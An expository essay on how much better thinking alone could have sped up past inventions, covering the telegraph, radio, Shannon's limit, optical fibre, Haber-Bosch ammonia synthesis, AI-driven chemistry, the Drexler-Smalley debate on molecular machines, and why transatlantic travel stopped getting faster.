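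Hertz didn't see his waves as a means of communication. When an engineer asked him in 1889 whether they could carry telephone calls, he answered that waves at the frequencies of speech would be hundreds of kilometres long and would need a mirror as big as a continent. He was right about the mirror, but he missed that a sender can use a much shorter wave and vary its strength in step with the voice.

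Guglielmo Marconi knew far less theory than Hertz but was much more interested in distance. From 1895 he tried taller aerials, connections to the earth and more power, and by 1899 he was signalling across the English Channel. Physicists had good reason to doubt that he could go much further, because radio waves bend only a little round obstacles and a straight line from Cornwall to Newfoundland passes about 240 kilometres below the surface of the sea. On 12 December 1901, in St John's, Newfoundland, Marconi reported hearing three dots, the letter S, from his transmitter in Cornwall, some 3,500 kilometres away.

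Some engineers have since doubted that Marconi heard the transatlantic signal, because he was listening in daylight, when such signals are weakest. But two months later, aboard the liner *Philadelphia*, he recorded readable messages on paper tape at about 2,500 kilometres. Physicists had calculated that radio waves bend only weakly around the Earth, and bending alone could not have carried them nearly that far.

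The waves had bounced off an electrified layer of the upper atmosphere, which forms when sunlight knocks electrons loose from the thin gas there and which turns long radio waves back towards the ground. Oliver Heaviside and Arthur Kennelly each proposed such a layer in 1902, and Edward Appleton and Miles Barnett detected it in 1924. Maxwell's equations correctly predict how waves behave when they meet a layer like this, but nobody could deduce from them that the Earth has one. That depends on how this planet and its air happened to turn out, so someone had to observe it.

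A better thinker might have predicted long-distance radio well before Marconi achieved it, by combining Maxwell's equations with the physicist Balfour Stewart's 1882 suggestion that electric currents high in the atmosphere cause the small daily wobble in compass readings. The prediction would have been shaky, since nobody knew how high the conducting layer was or how well it carried current, and the easiest way to find out was probably to build a large transmitter and listen.

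Radio extended the reach of communication more than its speed. A ship out of sight of land and other ships had been unable to send any message, but with radio its operator could call for help in seconds. Radio did little to speed up messages between London and New York, which cables already carried in minutes. An operator with a Morse key sent perhaps 20 words a minute, or about 10 bits a second.

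### Shannon's limit

Jenkin had argued from experiment that a cable has a top speed. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, proved what the top speed is for a channel with random noise. His formula, from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, is

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the bandwidth (the range of frequencies the channel passes, in hertz), and S/N is the signal power divided by the noise power. In rough terms, a channel of bandwidth B can carry 2B independent values each second. Noise blurs each value, so the receiver can tell apart only about √(1 + S/N) levels, which means each value carries about ½ log₂(1 + S/N) bits. Multiplying the number of values per second by the bits per value gives the formula.

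A telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 Hz and a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise has a capacity of 3,000 × log₂(1,001), or about 29,900 bits per second. Adding signal power brings diminishing returns. Doubling the power adds only about 3,000 bits per second, and doubling the capacity would take a signal about a million times as powerful as the noise.

Shannon proved that some code can make errors as rare as you like at any rate below C, but that no code can do so above C, however clever its designer. The first result was surprising because engineers had generally assumed that greater reliability meant slower transmission. If you send every bit three times and let the receiver take a majority vote, for example, errors become rarer but the rate falls to a third. To drive errors towards zero this way, you must drive the rate towards zero too. Shannon showed that the sender can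 instead hold the rate just under C and make errors as rare as you like by using long enough blocks.

Shannon proved that good codes exist but did not supply a usable one. He imagined picking code words at random, showed that the average code made this way does well, and concluded that at least one good code must exist. To read such a code, a receiver would have to compare the incoming signal with every code word. If each block of 1,000 bits carries 500 bits of message, there are 2⁵⁰⁰ code words, or about 10¹⁵⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

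Practical codes that came close to Shannon's minimum signal power took another 45 years. Robert Gallager described a family of codes that could have done so in his 1960 doctoral thesis at MIT, but the computers of the time were too weak to decode long ones at a useful speed, and most researchers forgot about them. In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented "turbo codes", which needed only about 17 per cent more power than the minimum. Other researchers then revived Gallager's codes, and by 2001 a very long one came within about 1 per cent in simulation. Phones use shorter blocks to avoid delay, so they need somewhat more power. Even so, there is little headroom, meaning the gap between the best that people now achieve and the best that is possible. A superintelligence would gain almost nothing by designing better codes for this kind of channel.

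Users still got far more than 30,000 bits per second out of their telephone wires. Modem speeds rose from 300 bits per second in 1962 to 33,600 in 1996, on lines slightly better than the one in the example, and there they ran into Shannon's limit. But the 3,000 Hz restriction came mostly from filters and equipment in the telephone exchange. Broadband engineers bypassed these, used about a million hertz on the same copper, and reached millions of bits per second. Cable makers had got past Jenkin's ceiling in a similar way in the 1920s, when they wrapped the copper core in a magnetic alloy and raised the speed several times over. Jenkin and Shannon were both right, but their limits applied to a channel as described, and engineers could build a different one. When someone cites a proved limit to argue that a superintelligence could not do something, it's worth checking whether the proof rules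 out the goal itself or only one way of reaching it.

### Optical fibre

Visible and infrared light oscillates hundreds of trillions of times a second, so a beam of light has enormous bandwidth. In the early 1960s the difficulty was finding something to send it through. Fog and rain block a beam in the open air, and the glass fibres of the time lost 99 per cent of the light within about 20 metres.

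Charles Kao and George Hockham, of Standard Telecommunication Laboratories in England, argued in a 1966 paper that most of the light lost in glass fibre was lost to impurities, especially iron, and that the glass itself would scatter or absorb very little. Engineers measure loss in decibels, and every 10 decibels means a tenfold drop in power. Existing fibre lost about 1,000 decibels per kilometre. Kao and Hockham calculated that telephone companies could use fibre that lost less than 20, the level at which 1 per cent of the light remains after a kilometre. Kao then looked for purer glass, and by 1969 he and his colleagues had measured samples of fused silica that lost only about 5 decibels per kilometre.

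Nobody yet knew how to draw glass like that into a fibre with a core that guides light. Robert Maurer, Donald Keck and Peter Schultz at the glass company Corning stopped trying to purify ordinary melted glass and deposited silica from a vapour, which they could make extremely pure. After several years of failed and mediocre fibres, they made one in 1970 that lost 17 decibels per kilometre. Two years later they had a tougher fibre that lost 4, and in 1979 a Japanese group reached 0.2, a loss that leaves 1 per cent of the light after 100 kilometres.

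Kao's reasoning deserves a good deal of the credit. He showed glassmakers that the obstacle was removable and how much of it they had to remove. Without such a target, a company would have had little reason to fund years of work that produced bad fibre. But he could not have told Corning which recipe would work. A far better chemist might have found it in fewer attempts, but would probably still have needed some.

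The last big copper telephone cable across the Atlantic, opened in 1983, could carry about 4,000 calls at once. The first fibre cable, in 1988, could carry 40,000. MAREA, which Microsoft, Facebook and a partner finished in 2017, had a design capacity of 160 trillion bits per second, about 40 trillion times the rate of the 1866 telegraph. This growth was fast but fairly smooth. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) finds no jump in transatlantic capacity between 1956 and 2018 equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, although the group warns that the page contains uncorrected errors.

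### How much of the delay was for want of thought?

| Change | Theory | In use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic telegraph | 1854 | 1866 | About 10 days by steamship | Minutes, at about 4 bits per second |
| Radio | 1865 | Around 1900 | No contact with ships far out at sea | Seconds, at about 10 bits per second |
| Coding on telephone lines | 1948 | 1990s | 300 bits per second (1962) | 33,600 bits per second (1996) |
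| Transatlantic fibre | 1966 | 1988 | About 4,000 calls per cable | 40,000 calls, and 160 trillion bits per second by 2017 |

A much better mind could have shortened the wait for radio more than any other wait in this history. Hertz needed an induction coil, some metal and a dark room, and Whitehouse had owned bigger coils in the 1850s. The inventor David Hughes nearly made the discovery before Hertz. In 1879 he walked along a London street with a receiver and picked up sparks from a transmitter several hundred yards away, but visitors from the Royal Society told him that known effects explained it, and he published nothing for twenty years. Someone who took Maxwell seriously in 1865 could probably have demonstrated radio within a year or two. This is good evidence for the discovery step in the argument about superintelligence, because Maxwell's equations implied a large effect that no inventor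 had been looking for, and for two decades nobody followed them up with equipment that was already on sale.

Maxwell's equations summarised decades of laboratory work, so they did not come from thought alone. Inference's *Agents in the Ether* describes the telegraph industry, especially undersea cables, as the main setting for studying electricity in the mid-nineteenth century. Failed cable projects funded some of the measurements that later theory used.

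Better thinking could have produced Gallager's ideas about error-correcting codes in 1948, but not the chips needed to run them. It would have helped even less with the Atlantic cable. A cleverer electrician would have kept the cable out of the sun and avoided using induction coils, but he would still have needed ships, calm weather and about six times the money that Field could raise. He would also have had to convince investors that he was right and Faraday was wrong. A superintelligence might be very good at persuading investors, but that is a different ability from understanding cables, and this history doesn't measure it.

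Some of the remaining limits are much firmer than any that Field faced. Recent undersea cables gain capacity largely by carrying more fibres, because each fibre already works fairly close to its limit. Delay is limited by the speed of light, which in solid glass is about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a signal between London and New York takes nearly 30 milliseconds. In 2025, researchers at Microsoft and the University of Southampton reported a hollow-core fibre in which light travels almost at full speed and loses less power than in any solid fibre. If it were laid along the most direct route, the crossing would take about 19 milliseconds, which is roughly the minimum for any signal following the Earth's surface.

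## What does the history of chemical synthesis show?

The theory behind radio is short, and one person could work out most of what it implied. Chemistry is a harder test of what thinking can do. In 1926 Erwin Schrödinger published an equation that describes how atoms join, but nobody can solve it exactly for a molecule with more than one electron. Chemists had already been making new substances for a century by 1926, mostly by analogy, guesswork and repeated trial.

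### From urea to indigo

In 1828 the German chemist Friedrich Wöhler reported that he had made urea, which until then had come only from living bodies. He had been trying to make a salt called ammonium cyanate. The two contain the same atoms in the same numbers (one carbon, one oxygen, two nitrogen and four hydrogen), and gentle heat rearranges the salt into urea. Wöhler had first seen the crystals in 1824 and took four years to realise what they were. The belief that only life could make the substances of life faded over decades, although later textbooks said that he had refuted it at once. Nobody could have predicted his result, because chemists had no reliable idea of how atoms are arranged inside a molecule.

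William Perkin did have a prediction. In 1856, aged 18 and on holiday from the Royal College of Chemistry in London, he set out to make the malaria drug quinine. He knew how many atoms of each kind quinine contains, and the sum seemed to work:

2 C₁₀H₁₃N + 3 O → C₂₀H₂₄N₂O₂ + H₂O

The left side of the equation has a compound that he could make from coal tar, and the right side has quinine and water. But a balanced equation shows only that both sides have the same atoms. The reaction could not arrange them into quinine, and Perkin got a reddish-brown sludge. He tried again with aniline, a simpler compound, and got a black sludge. Alcohol extracted a purple liquid from it that dyed silk. Perkin's mauve started the synthetic dye industry. His aniline contained related compounds that became part of the dye, so a more careful chemist with pure aniline would have missed it. Chemists did not work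 out the exact structure of mauve until 1994.

Chemists understood the structure of indigo, a blue dye, long before they could sell a synthetic version. Adolf Baeyer began work on it in 1865, made it from simple chemicals in 1878 and had almost all of its structure by 1883. The German chemical company BASF bought rights to his methods, but the starting materials cost too much to compete with Indian plantations. In 1890 Karl Heumann, in Zurich, found better routes, and BASF developed one that began with naphthalene, a cheap product of coal tar. Its first step was too slow until 1896, when a thermometer broke in the vessel and the spilled mercury acted as a catalyst, speeding up the reaction. BASF began selling indigo in 1897, after spending about 18 million gold marks, close to its entire share capital. A more intelligent Baeyer might have found Heumann's route in 1883, but he would still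 have needed the factory, and either similar luck or a long search to find a catalyst.

### Vitamin B12

By the middle of the twentieth century chemists could plan much further ahead. In 1956 Dorothy Hodgkin worked out the structure of vitamin B12 by scattering X-rays from its crystals, so chemists knew exactly how the 181 atoms they had to put together were arranged. Robert Woodward at Harvard, widely regarded as the best living planner of syntheses, and Albert Eschenmoser at ETH Zurich began trying to make the vitamin around 1960. They finished in 1972 by a route of about seventy steps, with the help of about a hundred doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers.

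Woodward and Eschenmoser could not predict from theory which steps would work. One ring-forming reaction gave Woodward a product with the opposite three-dimensional shape to the one he expected. He took the puzzle to Roald Hoffmann, a young theorist, and in 1965 they published rules based on quantum mechanics for predicting the shape of the product in a whole family of reactions. Anyone who understood quantum mechanics could in principle have found these rules thirty years earlier, but no one looked for them until Woodward's experiment went wrong.

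No factory uses the Woodward–Eschenmoser route to make vitamin B12. Manufacturers grow bacteria that make it in warm water. The vitamin could therefore be made far more efficiently than by that route, and evolution had already produced a good deal of the possible improvement.

### Ammonia from the air

Nitrogen makes up 78 per cent of the air, but most plants can use it only after something has split its molecules and joined the atoms to other elements. By 1900 farmers relied heavily on sodium nitrate dug from the Chilean desert, and, as BASF recounts in its company history, people feared that the deposits would run out. The obvious alternative was to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen:

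N₂ + 3H₂ ⇌ 2NH₃

The arrows point both ways because ammonia also breaks up again. To find out which way a mixture will go, a chemist calculates the reaction quotient from the pressure that each gas contributes:

Q = p(NH₃)² / (p(N₂) · p(H₂)³)

At any given temperature, the two directions balance when Q equals a fixed value, the equilibrium constant K. If Q is below K, the mixture makes more ammonia. Doubling the total pressure without changing the proportions doubles each gas's pressure. The top of the fraction is then multiplied by 2² = 4 and the bottom by 2 × 2³ = 16, so Q falls to a quarter of its previous value. K depends only on temperature, so it does not change. A mixture that was in balance will therefore make ammonia until Q has risen back to K. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Carl Bosch, the engineer who built the process, explained intuitively that pressure favours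 ammonia because it takes up half the volume of its ingredients.

Low temperature also favours ammonia, because the reaction gives off heat and warming shifts the equilibrium back towards nitrogen and hydrogen. At 500 °C and ordinary pressure, only about 0.1 per cent of the gas is ammonia at equilibrium. Raising the pressure to 200 atmospheres increases this to about 18 per cent, and also cooling the gas to 200 °C increases it to about 86 per cent.

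This theory was good enough to reveal an experimental error. In 1905 Fritz Haber, the chemist who first made the process work, published a measurement. The physical chemist Walther Nernst thought on theoretical grounds that it was too high. Haber measured again and found that Nernst was right.

But the theory compares only the beginning and end of a reaction, not its speed. The two atoms in a nitrogen molecule share one of the strongest bonds in chemistry, and at 200 °C, where the equilibrium is so favourable, a mixture without a good catalyst would produce almost nothing in a human lifetime. Haber tried iron, then manganese and cerium, which worked better. In March 1909 he found that finely powdered osmium worked far better than any of them. The Catalysis Society of Japan (2023) gives his result as 8 per cent ammonia at 547 °C and 175 atmospheres. BASF's managers doubted that any steel vessel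 could survive such conditions. Bosch reportedly told them that he knew what the steel industry could do and that the company should take the risk.

Osmium was unsuitable for factory use. In his Nobel lecture, *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, Bosch (1932) recalled that the world's supply was a few kilograms, all of which BASF had bought. Osmium also turned into a vapour on contact with air. So Alwin Mittasch, who led the search for a replacement, had his assistants test almost anything that might work, using 24 small converters that ran day and night for years. According to Tokyo Tech, it took more than 10,000 experiments for Mittasch and Bosch to find a suitable catalyst. Bosch says the total eventually reached 20,000.

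The successful catalyst was iron, which Haber had already passed over. A sample of Swedish iron ore did unexpectedly well in late 1909, and Mittasch realised that its impurities were responsible. Pure iron is a poor catalyst for ammonia, but iron with a few per cent of aluminium oxide and potassium is excellent. No theory of the time could have predicted that mixture. According to Tokyo Tech, chemists clarified how the reaction proceeds only around 1940. The Fritz Haber Institute's *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis* (2025) describes researchers still working out what each ingredient of the industrial catalyst does.

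With today's knowledge, a far better mind could have skipped most of BASF's 20,000 catalyst tests. In 2001 a Danish group led by Jens Nørskov reasoned that a good catalyst must hold nitrogen neither too tightly nor too loosely. Molybdenum holds it too tightly and cobalt too loosely, so the group predicted that a compound of the two would work better than either, and tests confirmed it. But the prediction needed quantum mechanics, fast computers and decades of measurements on metal surfaces. Nobody had any of these in 1909, so a genius at BASF would have had to begin by collecting the measurements.

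Bosch then had to build a vessel to hold the gas. His first two production tubes had steel walls about 30 millimetres thick, and he put them in a reinforced concrete chamber in case they failed. Both burst after 80 hours. He suspected nitrogen, which according to the textbooks could make iron brittle, but chemical analysis showed none in the metal. He had trained as a metallurgist, so he looked at polished sections under a microscope. Hot hydrogen had seeped into the steel and reacted with the carbon that gives it strength, leaving a mass of tiny cracks.

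Every suitable metal that Bosch tested either broke down in the same way or let the hydrogen through. So he designed a reactor wall with two layers. A thin lining of soft steel sealed in the gas, and a strong outer jacket with small holes drilled in it held the pressure. A little hydrogen leaked through the lining, but it escaped through the holes before it could build up and attack the jacket. The first converter of this kind ran in March 1911.

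Bosch reached his solution almost entirely by thinking, and it used materials he already had. A better-read engineer might have expected the problem. French chemists had shown in the 1860s that hydrogen passes through red-hot iron, and William Johnson had described in 1875 how it makes iron brittle. Nobody at BASF connected these findings to the new reactor, but a mind that had read and remembered everything might well have done so. It would still have needed tests to learn whether the steel would last for days or years.

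The plant at Oppau opened in September 1913, and Tokyo Tech gives its capacity as 6,500 tons a year. World ammonia production is now about 180 million tons a year, according to Borchers in *Zahlen, bitte! 180 million tons of ammonia thanks to the Haber-Bosch process*. BASF's *Ammonia synthesis* reports that three-quarters of all ammonia goes into fertiliser. Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in 2008 that this fertiliser fed nearly half the people then alive.

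Manufacturers also use ammonia to make nitric acid, which they need for most military explosives. When war began in 1914, the British navy cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate. By 1915, Bosch's engineers were turning ammonia into nitrates on a large scale, and many historians think Germany would otherwise have run out of munitions long before 1918. This invention began with a few grams of osmium on a laboratory bench, and few others have a better claim to disproportionate power. But BASF supplied most of the resources that turned it into power, and although the process kept Germany in the war, Germany still lost.

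### Planning backwards

The clearest case of pure thinking making chemists more capable is retrosynthesis, which E. J. Corey, later Woodward's colleague at Harvard, developed from the late 1950s. Chemists had usually picked a starting material that looked a bit like the target, then searched for reactions that would turn it into the target. Corey taught them to start with the target, find a bond that a known reaction could have formed, and cut it on paper, which gives one or two simpler molecules. The chemist repeats this with each molecule until every piece is something a supplier sells.

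Robert Robinson had used this kind of reasoning in 1917 to simplify the synthesis of tropinone, a relative of the drug atropine. Richard Willstätter's earlier route took more than a dozen steps and turned less than 1 per cent of the starting material into product. Robinson mentally divided the molecule into three simple pieces and joined them in a single flask. His yield was 17 per cent, and later chemists raised it above 90. Corey turned this reasoning into a procedure that students could learn.

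One of his rules was to prefer cuts that split the target into two parts of similar size. Suppose that a synthesis takes 21 reactions and each turns 80 per cent of its input into the next compound. If the chemist does them one after another, about 0.9 per cent of the material is left (0.8²¹). If the chemist instead builds two halves in ten reactions each and joins them in the last, each half goes through only eleven reactions, and about 8.6 per cent is left (0.8¹¹). The number of reactions is the same, but the yield is more than nine times as high, and the chemist needs no new reagent or instrument.

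Chemists still can't use retrosynthesis to determine whether a step will work on a particular molecule. A reaction that succeeds on a hundred similar compounds may fail on the next because a neighbouring group of atoms interferes.

### Machines that plan and test

Corey and his colleague Todd Wipke began to program computers to plan syntheses in the 1960s. For half a century such programs mostly chose from catalogues of known reactions, so they were good at routine molecules and poor at unusual ones. *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products* (Armstrong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes SynthEx, a system in which language models propose a strategy, write out each reaction as a set of changes to atoms and bonds, and then criticise and repair the result. In a test on 1,098 complicated natural compounds, a standard catalogue-based planner found complete routes from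 purchasable ingredients for 13.8 per cent, while SynthEx, with that planner's help on the easy parts, found routes for 63.9 per cent.

A route that is complete on paper may fail in the lab, so Armstrong and colleagues also asked ten chemists to rate key steps from SynthEx and from published human syntheses, without telling them which were which. The chemists rated the two sets about equally for feasibility, elegance and overall quality, and rated the human steps slightly higher only for strategic value. However, the comparison covered only the 47 of 70 targets for which SynthEx had chosen much the same strategy as the published human synthesis.

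For melonine, a compact plant compound with five rings, SynthEx chose a ring-closing step that Jieping Zhu, a co-author of the paper, had tried in the laboratory. His attempt failed because two parts of the molecule collided before the ring could close. SynthEx's version has a stiffer link at that point, which should keep them apart, and Zhu thinks it is worth testing. But one of the world's leading groups had also thought the earlier version looked promising before testing it.

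Routes from other planners have been tested in the laboratory. *ChemBART* (2026), from Peking University, reports routes that were shorter than published ones and gave yields more than 20 per cent better. In *ReTRACE* (2026), chemists adapted the plans for two molecules before the laboratory tests, so the tests covered the main idea of each route rather than the exact recipe.

Automated laboratories also let AI systems learn from their own experiments. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes a project with the company Molecule.one in which the language model GPT-5.4 proposed thousands of ideas, chemists chose four of the highest-ranked, and a robotic laboratory tested them. One idea was to add a mild oxidant to a reaction that drug chemists use to join nitrogen to carbon. After 10,080 small reactions, the average yield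 had risen from 16.6 to 25.2 per cent. Chemists repeated 14 of the combinations by hand and saw an improvement in 11. The work took three months. Of the other three ideas, the laboratory confirmed two and disproved one.

A later project shows roughly where the time goes. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI* reports that Google's Gemini 4 and the same laboratory invented and confirmed a new process in 31 days. A Russian-language news report, *ИИ спланировал 384 химических эксперимента за 30 минут* ("AI planned 384 chemical experiments in 30 minutes"), gives the schedule. Work began on 2 October, and the system had its idea within three days. By 12 October it had planned 384 experiments, a task that took it half an hour. Chemists checked and corrected the plan, and the first tests were disappointing. Even if all the thinking up to 12 October had taken no time,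 the project would still have lasted about three weeks. Better thinking might have saved more time than faster thinking if it had avoided the disappointing tests.

Some searches now need very few trials. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents running a machine that deposits thin films of a battery material. In 18 experiments, some of them chosen because the agents expected them to fail, the system found that good crystals grow only between 650 and 690 °C. New Atlas reports that machine learning cut the list of experiments to 28 in a search for a catalyst that makes ammonia at room temperature. The best mixture made ammonia seven times as fast as the researchers' earlier method. Reasoning partly explains why this search took so many fewer tests than Mittasch's 20,000, but the researchers had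 also given the program detailed information about how each metal behaves, which somebody had to measure first.

These counts are a poor guide to how many experiments thinking can replace. Robots make experiments so cheap that a sensible planner may run ten thousand where ten well-chosen ones might do. The robots also still need people, as Sisson reports in *Scientific American* (*Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, 2026).

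### Molecular machines

The largest claims about what a superintelligence might do with chemistry concern machines built atom by atom. K. Eric Drexler popularised the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked it out in technical detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). He proposed devices that would hold reactive molecules and bring them together at a chosen spot, so that a computer program could control where each new piece of a structure goes. In ordinary chemistry, by contrast, molecules in a liquid meet at random.

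Drexler relied on a living example and a calculation. The example is the ribosome, the part of a cell that strings amino acids together in whatever order the genetic instructions specify. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls it the only existing programmable machine of this kind. The calculation is that a moving part a million times smaller can go through its cycle about a million times as often. A factory made of such parts could therefore produce far more for its weight than any existing one, and it could also make more factories.

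Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, thought such devices were impossible. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduced an exchange of letters between the two. Smalley originally objected that controlling a reaction requires controlling every atom near it, and that there is no room for that many manipulators, or "fingers", because they are made of atoms too. He also argued that the atoms being moved would stick to the fingers.

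Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. He pointed out that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry without gripping each atom, because an atom's neighbours in the molecule already hold it. Smalley accepted the comparison but wrote that enzymes work in water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel, silicon or most of the other materials that modern technology needs. He challenged Drexler to name a chemistry that was as precise as that of enzymes but worked without water.

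Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Machinery would carry the reacting molecules into place and prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping apart molecules that should not meet. Chemists already make metals, semiconductors and diamond without water, and he wanted to add control over molecules' positions to such methods. If a step gave the wrong product, the designer could choose different ingredients or a different target. Smalley replied that pushing two molecules together usually causes some reaction, but seldom the one you want, and that he had seen no evidence that the list of reliable reactions was "anything but a very, very short list".

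Drexler won the argument about fingers and most of the argument about water. In the 1980s Alexander Klibanov had shown that some enzymes work in almost dry organic solvents. The Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* reprints a June 2004 letter in which Drexler said that no scientist had been willing to endorse Smalley's claim that controlled synthesis needs water. But Smalley's point about the short list still stands, because only experiments can show how long the list is. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict what range of reactions, speeds and error rates such systems would achieve. Progress since then has been modest. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester made a molecular ring that travels along a track and picks up three amino acids in order. It works slowly and in solution, and nobody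 has built the kind of general factory Drexler described.

In the nanotechnology supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence could probably build nanoscale machines by starting with ribosomes. A ribosome can make only proteins, but proteins can build other things, such as the minerals in bone. A designer could therefore use proteins to make crude tools, then use those to make stiffer and more precise ones. They argue that evolution would not have found this path because a half-finished manipulator arm is useless to the organism that carries it. They say that going from biology to such machines seems "mostly like a cognitive challenge", and they don't expect testing to take very long.

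Yudkowsky and Soares support the claim that there is headroom by citing a design by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, who calculated in 1998 that an artificial red blood cell with a diamond shell could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as a natural one of the same volume. This is decent evidence that better designs are possible, but much weaker evidence about discovering them. They themselves write that a first idea for a very new and complex design is almost guaranteed to run into trouble.

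*For FAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the case for "friendly AI", disputes that the obstacle is a lack of intelligence. It points out that moving single atoms means overcoming large binding energies, and that Schrödinger's equation gets much harder to solve as the number of particles grows. It compares the task to building a Lego model by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded. Yudkowsky and Soares use nearly the same image for ordinary chemistry, and say that molecular machines would be like placing each brick by hand. These views are compatible, because building with molecular machines may be easy once they exist, but ordinary chemistry would have to produce the first ones.

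A narrower objection is that nobody could build such a machine in one attempt, however clever the plan. Existing data cover only existing molecules, so a designer who invents a new kind of molecular part will have to make some and measure how they behave. Defenders reply that a superintelligence could use only parts whose behaviour it can predict, include tests in the plan, and try many designs at once, since only one has to work.

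Trying many designs at once is a good strategy if they fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose a machine has 50 new parts, each with a 95 per cent chance of working as designed. The chance that all of them work the first time is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, but with a hundred independent designs, at least one is almost certain to succeed. If all hundred rest on the same mistaken assumption, however, they will all fail. For example, if Bosch had ordered a hundred different converters in 1910 and each had held its hot hydrogen in unlined carbon steel, all their tubes would have burst.

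A superintelligence would presumably know this and test designs that rest on different assumptions, with sensors in each to show why it failed. It might then need only a few rounds of testing where human engineers would need hundreds. The length of each round would depend on what was being tested. Reactions between small molecules can finish in seconds, which would help keep the testing phase short. Wear and slow damage take longer to appear. Bosch's tubes, for example, held for 80 hours before they burst.

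## What does the history of transport show, and how common are sudden leaps?

Passengers cross the Atlantic no faster than they did in the 1960s, although engineers have kept improving the communications cables on the seabed. For 27 years Concorde carried a few people across in half the usual time, but that service ended. Transport is therefore a useful check on the idea that people keep pushing a technology towards its physical limits once they know how. It has also produced several of the most sudden leaps ever measured.

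### From sail to Concorde

The research group AI Impacts has collected record speeds for Atlantic crossings by vehicles that carried, or could have carried, a living person. The group took the figures from online sources and did not verify them. The last column below gives the time each vehicle would take to travel 3,000 nautical miles, roughly the distance from London to New York, at its record speed.

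| Year | Vehicle | Average speed (knots) | Time for 3,000 nautical miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1493 | Columbus's second voyage | 5.8 | 22 days |
| 1841 | Paddle steamer | 11 | 11 days |
| 1884 | Steamship *Oregon* | 18.6 | 7 days |
| 1909 | Liner *Mauretania* | 26 | 5 days |
| 1919 | Alcock and Brown's bomber | 106 | 28 hours |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 | 17 hours |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 | 10 hours |
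| 1958 | Comet jet airliner | 486 | 6 hours |
| 1973 | Concorde | 1,035 | 3 hours |
| 1974 | SR-71 spy plane | 1,569 | 2 hours |

From 1841 to 1909, liners competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial prize for the highest average speed across the Atlantic, and the record rose by about a fifth of a knot a year. Then in June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, at four times the speed of the best liner. Paying passengers had to wait another twenty years for a regular aeroplane service, and almost forty for jets.

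The jets of the 1960s were slightly faster than today's. MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* gives the Boeing 707's cruising speed as 525 knots and that of airliners in 2009 as 480 to 510. According to National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026), Concorde carried its first passengers in 1976 and halved the journey time between London and New York. After Concorde's last flight in 2003, the trip again took about seven hours instead of about three.

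### Why airliners stopped getting faster

Part of the reason is physical. Air of density ρ resists a body moving at speed v with a force

D = ½ · ρ · v² · C · A

where A is the body's frontal area and C is a number that depends on its shape. Power is force times speed, so the power an engine must supply to overcome drag grows with the cube of speed. But a faster trip takes less time, so the energy for the whole journey grows only with the square. Slate works out that flying 10 per cent faster takes 21 per cent more energy (1.1² = 1.21). The engines would have to deliver 33 per cent more power (1.1³ = 1.33).

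An aeroplane can avoid much of this extra drag by flying higher. Lift and drag both depend on air density times the square of speed (ρv²), so a pilot who flies faster in suitably thinner air keeps both the same, and each kilometre takes about as much energy as before. This helps to explain why flying 15 per cent slower would save only 5 to 7 per cent of the fuel, a University of Cambridge result reported by Fortune (2025), whereas the square law alone would suggest 28 per cent.

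Flying higher helps less near the speed of sound, where shock waves form and drag rises steeply. A large airliner cruising at about 85 per cent of the speed of sound gets roughly 17 units of lift for each unit of drag. Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound, got about 7. It had only about 100 seats and burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747.

Airlines could have flown a little faster without going supersonic, but they preferred to save fuel. An engine's thrust depends on how much air it moves each second and how much speed it adds to that air, while the energy it uses depends on the square of the added speed. An engine that adds half as much speed to twice as much air therefore gets the same thrust for half the energy, which is why modern engines have front fans nearly ten feet across. Mark Drela, an aeronautics professor at MIT, explains that these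 engines work best at somewhat lower speeds, and that a slower aircraft can also have a smaller, lighter wing. Contrary Research reports that the average fuel burn of new jets has fallen by half since 1960. Airliners kept improving, but in fuel efficiency, which passengers notice in fares, rather than in speed.

Supersonic flight also faced a political limit because of its noise. Drela calls the sonic boom "pretty much a show-stopper". In the 1960s the US military made supersonic test flights over Oklahoma City, Chicago and St Louis. The booms broke windows and angered the people below, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *FAA拟解禁超音速客机* (2026) ("The FAA plans to lift the ban on supersonic airliners"). In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over US land, and many other countries had similar rules.

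However, no such ban covered the open Atlantic, where Concorde flew legally until it retired, so noise rules can't directly explain why nobody replaced it there. They may explain a good deal indirectly, because they closed most of the other routes on which a supersonic airliner could have made money, and airlines ended up flying only 14 Concordes. With more routes, manufacturers might have sold hundreds and paid for a better second model. It's hard to say how much of the failure to replace Concorde was due to fuel and how much to noise.

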